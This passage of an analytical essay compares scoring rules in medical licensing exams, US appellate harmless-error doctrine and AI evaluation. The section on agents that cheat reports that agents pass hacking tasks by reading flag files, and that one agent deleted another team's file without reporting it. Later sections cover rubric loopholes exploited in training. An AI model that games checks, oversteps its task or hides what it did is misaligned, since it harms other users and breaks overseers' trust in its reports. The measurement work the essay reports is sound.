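| Placenta praevia; orders the scan and a blood count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Placenta praevia; orders the scan and a pelvic examination | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wrong diagnosis; orders only a blood count | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Placenta praevia; orders the scan and nine other steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

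Averaging produces some odd results. A candidate who orders an examination that could kill the patient gets three quarters of the marks. One who misses the diagnosis and does almost nothing gets half marks, because two of the four key features are things to avoid. A candidate who orders the right scan but too many other tests scores lower than both, even if none of the tests is dangerous. Some other medical exams fail a candidate outright for a dangerous act.

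The Council uses the term "killer" response for a choice that reduces the score for a key feature to zero. It warns that too many of them make a question worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones, and reserves them mainly for lists with too many answers and for harm that nobody else would prevent. If a new doctor orders an unnecessary angiogram, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels, a specialist will probably cancel it, but there may be nobody to stop the same doctor from sending a patient home in the middle of the night.

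Some key features have several parts. For a patient with repeated seizures, candidates get a quarter of a point for asking about each of four possible causes: alcohol, illicit drugs, medication and diabetes. For a patient with a painful, swollen calf, they score only if they ask about at least five of six risk factors for a blood clot. The Council generally prefers to weight items equally, because research found that unequal weights did not make scores more reliable.

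### Why routine steps earn nothing

The list for the bleeding case also includes routine steps such as taking a blood count and setting up an intravenous line. These may be sensible, but they earn no points and count towards the limit of six.

Strong and weak candidates both tend to get routine steps right, so points for those steps do little to distinguish them. Suppose a scheme gave one point for each of ten steps that everyone takes and each of the four that matter. A candidate who got two of the four wrong would score 12 out of 14, or 86%, but only 50% if the routine steps didn't count. The Council describes leaving them out as separating the signal from the noise. In a case of knee pain, for example, candidates might list several reasonable diagnoses, but only septic arthritis, an infected joint, would earn a point, because new doctors are the most likely to miss it.

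Giving points for partial reasoning works only if examiners can agree on which steps matter, and there is good evidence that they can. In a 1995 study, the people who run medical students' hospital training across Canada endorsed 92% of the key features that an exam committee had chosen. When given only the problem, the patient's age and the clinical situation, they named 94% of the committee's key features themselves.

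### Many short cases

Ignoring routine steps also saves time. Before 1992, the Canadian exam used long cases that followed a patient from the first complaint through examination, tests and treatment to follow-up. About ten of these fit into three and a half hours, compared with 32 key-feature cases.

The number of cases matters because doing well on one is a poor guide to doing well on another. Scores on any two cases typically share less than 10 to 15% of their variation. A candidate who handles a heart attack perfectly may know very little about seizures, and a more detailed question about the heart attack won't reveal that.

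Test designers measure how consistent an exam's scores are with a figure called reliability, which normally runs from 0 to 1. The Spearman–Brown formula relates the reliability *R* of an exam to the number of cases, *k*, and the average correlation between two cases, *r*:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The Council's 32 cases had a reliability of about 0.70, which implies an average correlation (*r*) of about 0.07. Ten cases of the same quality would have a reliability of only about 0.42. Ten long cases might do better, since each presumably gives examiners more information than a short one, but they would need an average correlation of about 0.19, nearly three times as high, to match 0.70. Each additional short case raises reliability by less than the one before. By this formula, it would take about 55 short cases to reach 0.80, although the Council's own estimate is 45 to 50.

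Earlier studies of key-feature exams reported reliability from 0.49 to 0.80. In *An innovative method to assess clinical reasoning skills*, Amini, Moghadami and colleagues (2011) gave 135 top Iranian medical students four hours to answer 20 questions and got a reliability of 0.83. They attributed the improvement to partial credit. That may be right, but they didn't run the same exam without it, and all their questions were about emergency medicine, which may have made performance more consistent across questions.

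Examiners in several other countries, including Australia and Switzerland, adopted the key-feature approach. The Medical Council of Canada itself dropped the key-feature component of its exam in 2025.

### Asking for the evidence

The Council told writers of key-feature questions to ask only about actions and decisions, not the reasoning behind them. So a candidate who leaves out the pelvic examination because they didn't think of it gets the same point as one who leaves it out knowing it could be fatal.

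The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), one of the two organisations that run the USMLE, has developed a test format in which examinees give some of their reasoning as well as their answer. Runyon's *Improving how we evaluate clinical reasoning skills through innovations in assessment* compares the format to a mathematics test on which students must show their working and circle their answer.

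In the new format, called SHARP, the student reads a patient's medical record, types a short answer to a clinical question, and then picks out the details in the record that justify it. *SHARP (SHort Answer, Rationale Provision)* (2024) reports a trial in which 177 fourth-year students from 20 US medical schools answered 35 of these questions. On average, 44% of students answered a question correctly, ranging from 4% for the hardest to 76% for the easiest. A computer did all the scoring, and the reliability was 0.76. By November 2025 NBME researchers had published a second study with evidence for the format's validity, and NBME (2025) was considering adding such questions to its existing exams.

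Designers of a question with two tasks, like those of a two-part olympiad problem, have to choose whether to give points for each part separately or only to students who get both right. A lucky diagnosis with irrelevant evidence gets half marks under the first rule and none under the second.

Picking out details is also easier than explaining them. A student could guess the diagnosis first and then look for anything in the record that seems to fit. An older format that Amini and colleagues used makes this a little harder. Students have to name the two most likely diagnoses, list the features of the case that bear on them, and say whether each feature counts for or against.

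### Long answers from AI models

Suppose an AI model answers the bleeding case with four possible diagnoses, placenta praevia first, and ten recommended steps, which include the right scan and nothing dangerous. This answer would score highly under a scheme with a point for every sensible step, but it would get 0 under key-feature scoring because it names more than one diagnosis and more than six steps. The same answer with only the first diagnosis and six of the steps, including the scan, would get full marks.

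In an emergency, a doctor has to know what to do first, and a long list leaves that decision to the reader. That is a reason to give the list a zero even if it contains everything the doctor needs, though the score seems harsh. The rule would make less sense for a question that asked for every diagnosis worth considering. The rule is also easier to apply to a menu than to ordinary prose, where a grader would have to decide whether "order the usual blood tests" is one step or five.

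Software that looks for key findings in free text penalizes extra material much less. *"Cephalgia" or "migraine"?* (Runyon, Harik and Barone, 2022) describes a system that NBME built to score the notes candidates wrote after seeing an actor play a patient. The system searched for each important finding in many wordings, so that "wakes up at night coughing" could count as "nocturnal cough". Each finding it detected added a fixed amount to the score, and irrelevant findings had no effect. But candidates could also list up to three diagnoses, and they lost points for an implausible one or for putting them in the wrong order. NBME never used the system in a live exam, because the exam was discontinued.

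Candidates had ten minutes to write each note, which limited how much they could include. An AI model can repeat every detail of a case in seconds and collect the points for all the important findings without showing that it can distinguish them from the rest. If it also listed every diagnosis it could generate, it would start to lose points to penalties.

The traditional mathematics olympiad scale mostly ignores irrelevant material. A complete proof surrounded by pages of unnecessary work still gets the full 7 points if the marker can find and follow it. A model that tries three approaches and makes 2 points' worth of progress on each gets 2, however many true statements and famous theorems it includes. Adding up the points from all three would give it 6, the same as a complete solution with a minor error.

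SHARP questions would test whether a model can tell relevant details from irrelevant ones, but only if there is a limit on how many it may select or a penalty for bad choices. Otherwise it could select the entire record, which is bound to contain the right evidence.

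## Errors that fail the whole performance

Averaging lets good work make up for bad. In the Canadian exam, a candidate who orders the dangerous pelvic examination can still get 0.75 on the bleeding case, and will average 0.99 if they handle the other 31 cases perfectly. US appeal courts and some medical examiners treat certain mistakes as disqualifying errors, which fail the whole performance however good the rest is.

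### Critical and dangerous actions

The oral exam that ABEM replaced in 2026 had seven cases in its final form. In five of them the candidate treated a simulated patient, and the examiner gave eight separate ratings from 1 to 8. Most were for skills such as collecting information, managing the patient and communicating, but one was for how the patient actually fared, so ABEM graded the outcome alongside the reasoning. Examiners used these guidelines:

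| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 7–8, very acceptable | Confident and correct, with current treatments and concern for the patient's wider needs |
| 5–6, acceptable | Several minor errors or inefficiencies, but adequate care |
| 3–4, unacceptable | The candidate missed a critical action or took a dangerous one |
| 1–2, very unacceptable | Gross negligence, or too little knowledge to get beyond routine steps |

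Critical actions are steps that the examiner requires, and dangerous actions are steps that could seriously harm the patient. The American Board of Emergency Medicine chose the critical actions for each case in advance and linked each one to a rating. If the candidate performed the action, the examiner had to give at least 5 on that rating. If not, the examiner could give at most 4, however well the candidate did otherwise.

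This rule capped one rating and did not affect the other seven, so a candidate who forgot a vital treatment could still get 8 for communication. The rule also guaranteed that even a clumsy candidate who performed the critical action would get an acceptable score on the linked rating.

The American Osteopathic Board of Emergency Medicine (AOBEM), which certifies emergency physicians from the osteopathic branch of US medicine, has a much harsher rule. According to AOBEM's *Oral Exam*, candidates treat eight simulated patients and must reach a minimum total score. They fail "regardless of the final score" if they fail two cases, or if they make one serious error that kills a patient or has a high probability of causing death or harm. Leaving out a necessary step also counts as an error.

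The rule covers probable harm as well as actual deaths, so a candidate who gives a simulated patient a dangerous drug fails even if the patient survives.

Suppose a candidate orders the pelvic examination for the bleeding patient and makes no other mistakes in eight cases. Under the Canadian method of averaging, the candidate would score 0.97. Under ABEM's guidelines, the dangerous action would cap at least one rating in that case at 4. Under AOBEM's rule, the candidate might fail the whole exam, depending on whether the examiners thought harm was highly probable or only possible. AOBEM doesn't publish a threshold for this.

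Failing someone for one lapse is easier to defend as a way to protect patients than as a measurement of ability. A dangerous doctor who passes may kill somebody, while a good one who fails by mistake has to retake an exam. As a measurement, the rule is weak because performance on one case is a poor guide to performance on others.

### Defects that undo a trial

US appeal courts usually uphold a conviction if they find that a trial error was harmless. The exception is structural errors, which are so basic that the court reverses without asking whether they changed the result.

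The modern definition of structural error comes from *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a coerced confession. The Court distinguished structural defects from "trial errors", which happen while the two sides are presenting their cases. Judges can weigh a trial error against the rest of the evidence. They can't do this when the defendant had no lawyer or the judge was biased, because the defect affected how the whole trial worked. The Court classed coerced confessions as trial errors, although few things do a defendant more damage, so an error can be very harmful without being structural.

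Another example is a judge's faulty explanation of "reasonable doubt" to the jury, which may convict only if the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. According to LexPlug's *Sullivan v. Louisiana*, a summary of a 1993 Supreme Court case, appeal judges can't treat this mistake as harmless because they would have to decide whether it affected the jury's verdict. A jury that applied the wrong standard never reached a valid verdict, so the judges would be guessing what an imaginary jury would have decided.

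Edwards (2024), in *A Scientific Framework for Analyzing the Harmfulness of Trial Errors*, lists 11 types of structural error, including denying the defendant a public trial, trying someone twice for the same offence and choosing jurors by race. Edwards expects courts to add more, and the current list is open to argument. In 2017 the Supreme Court noted that it had automatically reversed convictions for racial discrimination in choosing trial jurors, but had never expressly called such discrimination a structural error.

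That observation comes from *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court's fullest attempt to explain what structural errors have in common. A jury had convicted Kentel Weaver of murdering a 15-year-old boy in Boston. The courtroom was too small for all the potential jurors, so for the two days of jury selection an officer turned away everyone else, including Weaver's mother. Weaver's lawyer thought this was constitutional and didn't object.

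The Court found at least three reasons for treating an error as structural:

- The right may have some purpose other than preventing wrongful convictions. Defendants may represent themselves, for example, although this usually makes a conviction more likely. It would make little sense to ask whether denying them this right had hurt their chances.
- The effect may be too hard to measure. If a judge refuses to let a defendant have a particular lawyer, nobody can know how the trial would have gone with that lawyer.
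- The error may always make the trial unfair, as it does when a defendant who can't afford a lawyer has to do without one.

The Court said the categories were not rigid, and more than one can apply to the same error. It put closed courtrooms mainly in the second category and accepted that a trial could be fair even if the courtroom was closed. This is hard to reconcile with Edwards's description of structural errors as ones that courts presume to taint the whole trial.

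*The Case Against Automatic Reversal of Structural Errors* (Shepard, 2008) proposes a single test, under which courts would reverse automatically only if a type of error contributes to the verdict in almost every case, and would otherwise check for harm case by case. Denying a defendant their chosen lawyer would then no longer lead to automatic reversal. The test is simpler than three overlapping reasons, but it seems unable to account for a right like self-representation, which doesn't exist to produce correct verdicts.

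Weaver would generally have got a new trial automatically if the lawyer had objected to the courtroom closure during jury selection and then raised it on direct appeal. Instead, Weaver asked for a new trial five years after the conviction, on the grounds that the lawyer had been incompetent. The Court therefore required evidence that an objection would probably have changed the result, or that the closure had made the trial fundamentally unfair. Weaver had evidence of neither, and lost. The automatic rule has these conditions because an early objection gives the trial judge a chance to open the courtroom, while a new trial many years later may be hampered by faded memories and lost evidence.

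### One misjudged item

A disqualifying error lets a single judgment decide the whole result, so it makes the grader's own mistakes more costly. Suppose an exam has ten disqualifying items, and for each there is a 1% chance that the examiner wrongly thinks a candidate has broken the rule. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that a blameless candidate fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If any single error fails the whole performance, a candidate who has an independent chance *e* of making an error on each of *n* items has a 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of failing. With ten items and a 1% error rate on each, that is about 9.6%. If each item were worth one point instead, candidates with the same error rate would lose an average of a tenth of a point.

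| Disqualifying items | Blameless candidates who fail, 1% error rate | Blameless candidates who fail, 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |

If the mistakes tend to affect the same candidates, fewer people fail wrongly, but a long list is still risky. The Council of Residency Directors in Emergency Medicine (CORD) represents the people who run US training programmes in the specialty. Its *Recommendations for Creation of Practice ABEM Certifying Exam Cases* (2026) advises including only one to three automatic failure criteria in each practice case modelled on ABEM's new exam. But if a real exam had eight cases with three criteria each, and breaking any one meant failing the exam, a 1% error rate on each criterion would fail 21% of blameless candidates.

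Clear wording keeps the error rate down. Two examiners will rarely disagree about whether a candidate ordered a pelvic examination, but are much more likely to disagree about whether an error had a "high probability" of causing harm.

An exam board could also require a second examiner to confirm each violation. If each examiner makes a false accusation on 1% of items, independently of the other, only 0.1% of candidates would wrongly fail over ten items. But more real violations would go unpunished. If each examiner notices 90% of them, both will notice only 81%.

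### AI agents that cheat

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, sometimes get the right result by cheating. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often this happens. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages their cheating rates on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) gives more of the results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* and reports that Gray Swan repeated each test variant five times.

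| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table don't mean much. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

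In one scenario, agents had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams of programmers. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This agent would have received full marks if graded only on the amount of free space.

Gray Swan's figures are shares of all runs, whether or not the agent completed the task, so we can't tell from them how many successes a rule against cheating would cancel. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured this for 22 models on 23 hacking challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the file that contained the flag. Counting those passes as failures lowers the success rate to 26.1%. Some models' scores were up to five times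 as high as they should have been.

Kouremetis also tried warning the models that cheating would mean automatic failure. The harshest version cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed challenges by cheating, and the warning made four models cheat more, so someone still has to check whether models obey the rule.

There are good reasons to void the result in both tests, but they differ. An agent that reads the flag from a file gives no evidence that it could have found the flag by hacking. Its pass is like the verdict of a jury given the wrong instructions. The agent that deleted the other team's file did free up the space, but it took a dangerous action to do so.

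The remedy should probably differ too. A court that reverses a conviction for a structural error usually orders a new trial, not an acquittal. Similarly, someone testing whether a model can hack could close the loophole and rerun the challenge, since a score of zero would wrongly suggest that the model had tried honestly and failed. But someone deciding whether to trust an agent with shared files should count the deletion against it even if it behaves perfectly on the second attempt.

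Disqualifying an agent also requires a clear definition of cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in records of the model's reasoning and actions. Its researchers had to revise the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and they warn that it may still miss some cheating.

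### Vetoes in AI training

Developers also use rubrics to train language models. An AI grader checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The instructions for writing criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an influential example of this approach, include an "essential" category for facts and safety checks whose omission "invalidates the response". But developers usually combine the criteria in a weighted sum, so an answer that misses an essential item only loses points, which it can make up by meeting other criteria.

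*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how training a small model with a weighted sum affected its medical advice. The model's score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria from physicians, which covered whether the answer made the right decision for the patient.

The researchers then divided the criteria into a few groups and gave points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Each group also had a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled the group's points but, like ABEM's critical actions, didn't affect the rest of the score. With this scheme, the physicians' criteria gave a score of 36.8, much better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's.

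Strictness itself may not have helped much. The score was 34.5 without the failure clauses and 36.3 when groups could earn partial credit, and both differences are small enough to be chance. Putting all the criteria into a single group gave 36.9. But the training method learns by comparing several answers to the same question, and with one group those answers all got the same score about two thirds of the time, so there was nothing to learn from the comparison.

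Other methods use a veto that cancels the entire score, as AOBEM's rule does. *V-Rubrics* (2026) applies one to questions about images. If the grader confirms that an answer contains a listed "pitfall", the model loses its points for both the reasoning and the final answer, even if the final answer is correct. The grader never sees the image, so it relies on the criterion to describe the pitfall accurately.

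*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Bessi, 2025) reports that Rubicon, an earlier system with a veto, improved a model's results on humanities benchmarks by 5.2 percentage points. The whole system produced that gain, and the veto may account for only a little of it.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured the contribution of a veto more directly. Their system looks for answers that exploit a loophole in the rubric and adds criteria to close it. In one case a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric only required "a script", so the model wrote a Python program. The system added a criterion that ruled out programming scripts. If a later answer breaks this criterion but satisfies nine others, a plain average gives it 0.9. With a veto, the score is

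(share of criteria satisfied) × (0 if the answer breaks any veto criterion, otherwise 1),

which is zero.

Li and colleagues used each rule to train a 7-billion-parameter model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model scored 5.3 with the veto and 3.4 with averaging. On InfoBench, which tests whether models follow detailed instructions, it scored 82.9 and 80.8 respectively. These gains are modest and come from one model that is small by current standards, but the veto also did better on the third benchmark.

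Li and colleagues warn that a veto magnifies the harm done by a bad criterion. Their AI judge decided whether an answer exploited a loophole by comparing it with a good reference answer. Human checkers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions when it had the reference and 67.1% when it didn't. They also trained a model with the less reliable judge and kept the veto. This model still scored higher on Arena-Hard than one trained on an ordinary rubric with no veto (4.4 against 2.0), but lower on InfoBench (77.4 against 81.2).

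## How appeal courts decide whether an error mattered

Most mistakes at a trial aren't structural errors, so US appeal judges have to decide whether they mattered. A "harmless" error may have done some harm, but too little to justify a new trial. The legal researcher Barry C. Edwards, who listed the 11 types of structural error, quotes a description of harmless error as "probably the most cited rule in modern criminal appeals".

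### Why courts gave up automatic reversal

From the middle of the nineteenth century, English appeal courts reversed nearly every judgment in which they found an error. *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited* (Greabe, 2016) reports that Parliament tried to stop this with statutes in 1873 and 1907, but judges largely ignored both. Reversals especially benefited convicted defendants, because English law did not allow them to be retried.

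American courts were just as strict, though they could hold a second trial. Harry T. Edwards's *To Err Is Human, but Not Always Harmless* (1995) describes a 1908 case in which the Missouri Supreme Court reversed a rape conviction because the charge said "against the peace and dignity of state" instead of "of the state", as Missouri's constitution required.

Automatic reversal also gave lawyers a reason to cause mistakes. A defence lawyer who expected to lose could try to get an error into the record and later use it to obtain a new trial. Looking back in 1946, the Supreme Court described trials of the period as "a game for sowing reversible error". Congress had responded in 1919 by telling federal appeal courts to ignore technical errors that did not affect the parties' "substantial rights". By 1926, 18 states had passed similar laws and courts in ten others had adopted similar rules, according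 to Michael Wetmore's *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity* (2026).

### Standards and burdens

Appeal judges first ask whether anyone made an error. A decision that was reasonable at the time isn't an error just because it turned out badly for the defendant. For example, a defence lawyer may reasonably choose not to pay for an expert analysis.

The judges then check whether the defence objected at the trial. If it didn't, the defendant has to satisfy the "plain error" rule, which is much harder. The error must be obvious, affect the defendant's substantial rights, and seriously damage the fairness, integrity or reputation of the proceedings. Harry Edwards, who was chief judge of the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C., complained that defendants often got the standard reply that the errors they had objected to were harmless and the others weren't plain.

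If the defence did object, the standard depends on the kind of error and the stage of the case. A prisoner whose appeals have failed can bring a separate lawsuit, called habeas corpus, to argue that the conviction violated the Constitution. Courts are less willing to overturn a conviction at that stage. They apply a different test to errors by the defendant's own lawyer.

| Error and stage | Leading cases | The conviction stands if | Who loses if the judges can't decide |
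|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, direct appeal | *Kotteakos* (1946) | the judges have "fair assurance" that the error did not substantially sway the verdict | Prosecution |
| Constitutional error, direct appeal | *Chapman* (1967) | the error was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt | Prosecution |
| Constitutional error, habeas | *Brecht* (1993), *O'Neal* (1995) | the error had no "substantial and injurious effect or influence" on the verdict | Prosecution |
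| Serious mistake by the defence lawyer | *Strickland* (1984) | there is no "reasonable probability" of a different result without the mistake | Defendant |

In *Kotteakos*, prosecutors had charged the defendants with a single conspiracy, but the evidence showed at least eight separate ones. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It told judges to ask whether the error itself had a substantial influence on the verdict, even if the rest of the evidence was enough to convict.

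In *Chapman*, a prosecutor had violated the Constitution by commenting on the defendants' silence at trial. The Court decided that some constitutional errors can be harmless, but only if the prosecution shows this beyond a reasonable doubt. Chapman won, but Barry Edwards (2026), in *Measuring Fairness*, points out that the ruling increased the range of errors that courts could excuse, so it was not a victory for defendants in general.

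The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993) set a standard for habeas cases that is easier for the prosecution to meet. Todd Brecht admitted shooting his brother-in-law but told the jury that the gun had gone off by accident. The prosecutor was allowed to point out that Brecht had told nobody this before hearing about his right to remain silent, but also improperly mentioned his silence afterwards. The improper remarks took up less than two pages of a 900-page transcript, and the Court ruled that they had not substantially influenced the verdict.

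Other judges had disagreed about this error for years. A Wisconsin appeal court overturned the conviction, the state's supreme court restored it, a federal district court overturned it again and a federal appeal court restored it. The Supreme Court then upheld it five to four. The courts did not all use the same standard, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court and the district court both applied the *Chapman* standard to the same record and reached opposite conclusions.

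Two years later, the Court held in *O'Neal* that a prisoner should win when the habeas judge is in "grave doubt" about an error's effect. This fits awkwardly with *Brecht*, in which the Court said that prisoners have to establish "actual prejudice". In 1996 Congress made habeas cases harder for prisoners to win in a different way. A federal court can now overturn a state court's ruling that an error was harmless only if no fair-minded judge could agree with that ruling.

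Under *Strickland*, a defendant who blames their own lawyer has to show a reasonable probability that the lawyer's mistake changed the result. The Court defined this as a probability "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". The defendant doesn't have to show that a different result was more likely than not, but "some conceivable effect" isn't enough, because almost anything a lawyer does could conceivably affect the result. Barry Edwards takes this standard to mean that the mistake must have raised the chance of conviction by some amount between 0 and 50 percentage points.

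Barry Edwards also suggests a reason for treating these errors differently. Prosecutors are best placed to avoid using a coerced confession, so they should have to prove that using it did no harm. The defence is better placed to prevent its own lawyer from overlooking a witness.

The differences between the standards may matter less in practice than their wording suggests. Barry Edwards writes that many appeal decisions wrongly put the burden on the defendant, and Wetmore notes that scholars have found little difference in how courts apply the various tests. Courts can also consider errors together, so several mistakes that would each be harmless alone may make a trial unfair.

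### Two readings of "harmless"

Harry Edwards distinguishes two ways of deciding whether an error was harmless. Under the guilt-based approach, judges leave out the tainted evidence and ask whether the rest proves the defendant guilty. Under the effect-on-the-verdict approach, they ask whether the error influenced the jury that heard the case.

Suppose a jury convicts Sam of robbing a petrol station. A camera filmed someone of Sam's build, the cashier identified Sam, and police found banknotes from the till in Sam's flat. The judge also let the prosecutor read out a statement in which an absent friend said Sam had planned the robbery. This was a constitutional error, because the defence never had a chance to question the friend. The jurors argued for two days without agreeing, asked to hear the friend's statement again, and convicted Sam an hour later.

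A court using the guilt-based reading would probably uphold the conviction, since the banknotes, the film and the cashier make a strong case. The jury had all the other evidence for two days and didn't convict, so a court using the effect-on-the-verdict reading could hardly be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the statement made no difference. It would probably order a new trial, and would do so even if the judges expected the next jury to convict Sam too.

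According to Barry Edwards, the two readings should normally disagree only when an error influences the jury's discussions without changing the result. An error that makes a conviction significantly more likely must have influenced how the jury reached its verdict, so an error that is harmful under the guilt-based reading should also be harmful under the other.

Juries deliberate in secret, and federal rules bar jurors from testifying about how they reached a verdict. In real appeals, judges therefore usually have to infer an error's influence from the trial record, which again means weighing the strength of the other evidence.

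The Supreme Court hasn't clearly chosen between the readings. *Kotteakos* and *Chapman* focus on the error's effect on the verdict, but the Court has sometimes pointed to overwhelming evidence of guilt instead. In 2012 it heard *Vasquez v. United States*, in which the defendant argued that the lower court had wrongly used the guilt-based reading. Several justices questioned whether there was any meaningful difference between the readings, and the Court dismissed the case without deciding it.

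### Who should decide guilt

Harry Edwards thinks the guilt-based reading is "dangerously seductive". A judge who reads a record full of evidence against the defendant naturally feels that a mistake didn't matter, but the judge hasn't seen the witnesses, and some of the most convincing ones may be wrong. Edwards also argues that calling errors harmless leaves people's rights unenforced and removes a reason to obey the rules. In one of his examples, a murder suspect confesses after police beat him. If the court excuses the use of the confession because four witnesses and a videotape also point to the suspect, the police and the prosecutor learn that they can get away with it.

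Another objection is that the Constitution gives the decision about guilt to a jury. A trial judge can't order a jury to convict, however strong the evidence is. An appeal judge who upholds a conviction because the defendant is obviously guilty arguably does much the same thing, since no jury has heard the case without the error. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the libertarian Cato Institute (2021) complained that a surprising number of lower courts treat an error as harmless if the judges think the defendant was probably guilty.

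The main defence of a forgiving rule is that new trials are expensive and, if they come late, may be less accurate than the original ones. In *Brecht*, the U.S. Supreme Court also gave weight to finality, the principle that a case should end at some point, and to the states' authority over their own criminal law. These arguments are strongest in habeas cases, which may come many years after the trial, and weaker on a first appeal, when most witnesses can probably still be found. They are reasons to make reversals rarer, but not reasons for judges to decide guilt themselves, since courts could also make reversals rarer by requiring an error to have had a larger effect on the verdict.

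The effect-on-the-verdict reading is hard to apply when the jury should have heard evidence but didn't. Nobody can measure the influence of a witness who never testified, so judges have to imagine a trial with that witness and compare it with the real one. Barry Edwards argues that every judgment about an error's effect involves such a comparison, even if judges say they are looking only at the actual jury.

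Harry Edwards admitted that judges cannot assess an error's influence without considering how strong the other evidence is, and that in doing so they can easily end up deciding guilt themselves. He welcomed *O'Neal* as a move towards judging errors by their effect on the verdict, but doubted that it would change what lower courts did.

### Making harm part of the right

Courts usually say that an error violated the defendant's rights and then ask whether it deserves a remedy. In 2018 the law professor Daniel Epps proposed making harm part of the definition of many rights instead. Sam's right to question witnesses would become a right not to be convicted on untested testimony. If the friend's statement made no difference to the verdict, the court would say that nobody had violated Sam's rights.

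Epps thinks this would make courts more honest. Today, they can announce a broad right and then weaken it by calling most violations harmless. Under Epps's approach, they would have to admit that they were narrowing the right itself.

Greabe replied in *Criminal Procedure Rights and Harmless Error* (2018), and Epps, in *The Right Approach to Harmless Error* (2020), answered three objections:

- Greabe asked why a trial judge should keep out the friend's statement if it violates Sam's rights only when it contributes to a conviction. Epps answered that in the middle of a trial the judge can't know that the statement will turn out to be harmless, so the safe course is to exclude it.
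- Under *Chapman* and *Brecht*, the definition of the right would seem to change between a direct appeal and a habeas case. Epps answered that the right would stay the same and only the test for enforcing it would change.
- Congress might find it harder to let wrongly convicted people sue over violations that courts had called harmless. Epps saw little reason for officials to pay damages if the error really made no difference, and thought that such lawsuits would still be possible if it did.

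Epps called the objection about trial judges possibly the toughest, and the answer to it seems adequate. But judges would still have to work out whether the friend's statement contributed to the verdict, and redefining Sam's right gives them no more evidence about that.

Greabe prefers a single test for all errors, whether constitutional or not. Courts would reverse unless it was "highly probable" that the error did not affect the judgment. They could also reverse to protect fundamental values, for example after racial discrimination or deliberate misconduct by an official, even if the defendant was clearly guilty.

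### What courts do in practice

Courts that use different readings seem to reach very different results. According to Barry Edwards, Solomon's *Causing Constitutional Harm* (2005) examined 263 published federal appeal opinions and found that courts using the guilt-based reading held the error harmless 93% of the time, compared with 47% for courts that looked at the effect on the trial.

Changing the reading would not necessarily cut harmless rulings in half. The courts chose their own approach, and a judge who has already decided to uphold a conviction may find it natural to write about how strong the evidence was. Suppose the reading made no difference and 140 of 200 errors were harmless under either. If judges wrote up 93 of the harmless errors and 7 of the harmful ones in terms of guilt, and the other 47 and 53 in terms of the effect on the trial, the harmless rates would be the same 93%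 and 47%.

Solomon also found that fewer than 20% of the analyses used any test for harm. So either the comparison rests on fairly few cases or Solomon had to infer which reading the judges meant. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the choice matters in some cases, but we can't tell from the study how many.

### Innocent people and harmless errors

In a 2008 article, the law professor Brandon Garrett studied the cases of 200 people whom DNA tests had cleared after their convictions. Wetmore uses Garrett's figures to argue that harmless-error review fails to protect the innocent. Among the exonerees whose cases produced written decisions, 32% had a court rule that an error was harmless. For 16%, or about 20 people, the court accepted that a complaint was valid but refused to help because it considered the error harmless. These were about a third of the 60 cases in which a court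 found a valid complaint.

(Wetmore also gives a figure of 26% for all 200 exonerees. That would be 52 people, which is more than the roughly 40 implied by the 32%, so the 26% presumably describes some other group.)

One of Wetmore's examples is Ron Williamson, who spent 11 years on Oklahoma's death row for murder. The state's appeal court found errors at the trial but thought that other evidence, including a dream that prosecutors had presented as a confession, outweighed them. DNA tests later cleared Williamson and identified the killer as Glenn Gore, a key prosecution witness.

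An Idaho jury convicted Christopher Tapp of rape and murder in 1998, largely because of a confession, even though DNA from the scene didn't match his. The appeal court agreed that police had violated Tapp's right to a lawyer on four days of questioning. It called the error harmless, partly because Tapp had made similar admissions in later interviews. In 2019 investigators found the real killer, who confessed.

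Tapp's case shows why it is hard to remove one piece of evidence and judge the rest. The court treated the later admissions as independent of the earlier ones. But police had already given Tapp details of the crime, and someone who has confessed once may repeat the story. A witness may also become more confident about identifying a suspect after learning that the suspect has confessed. Wetmore complains that courts miss these connections because they rarely look at how an investigation developed step by step.

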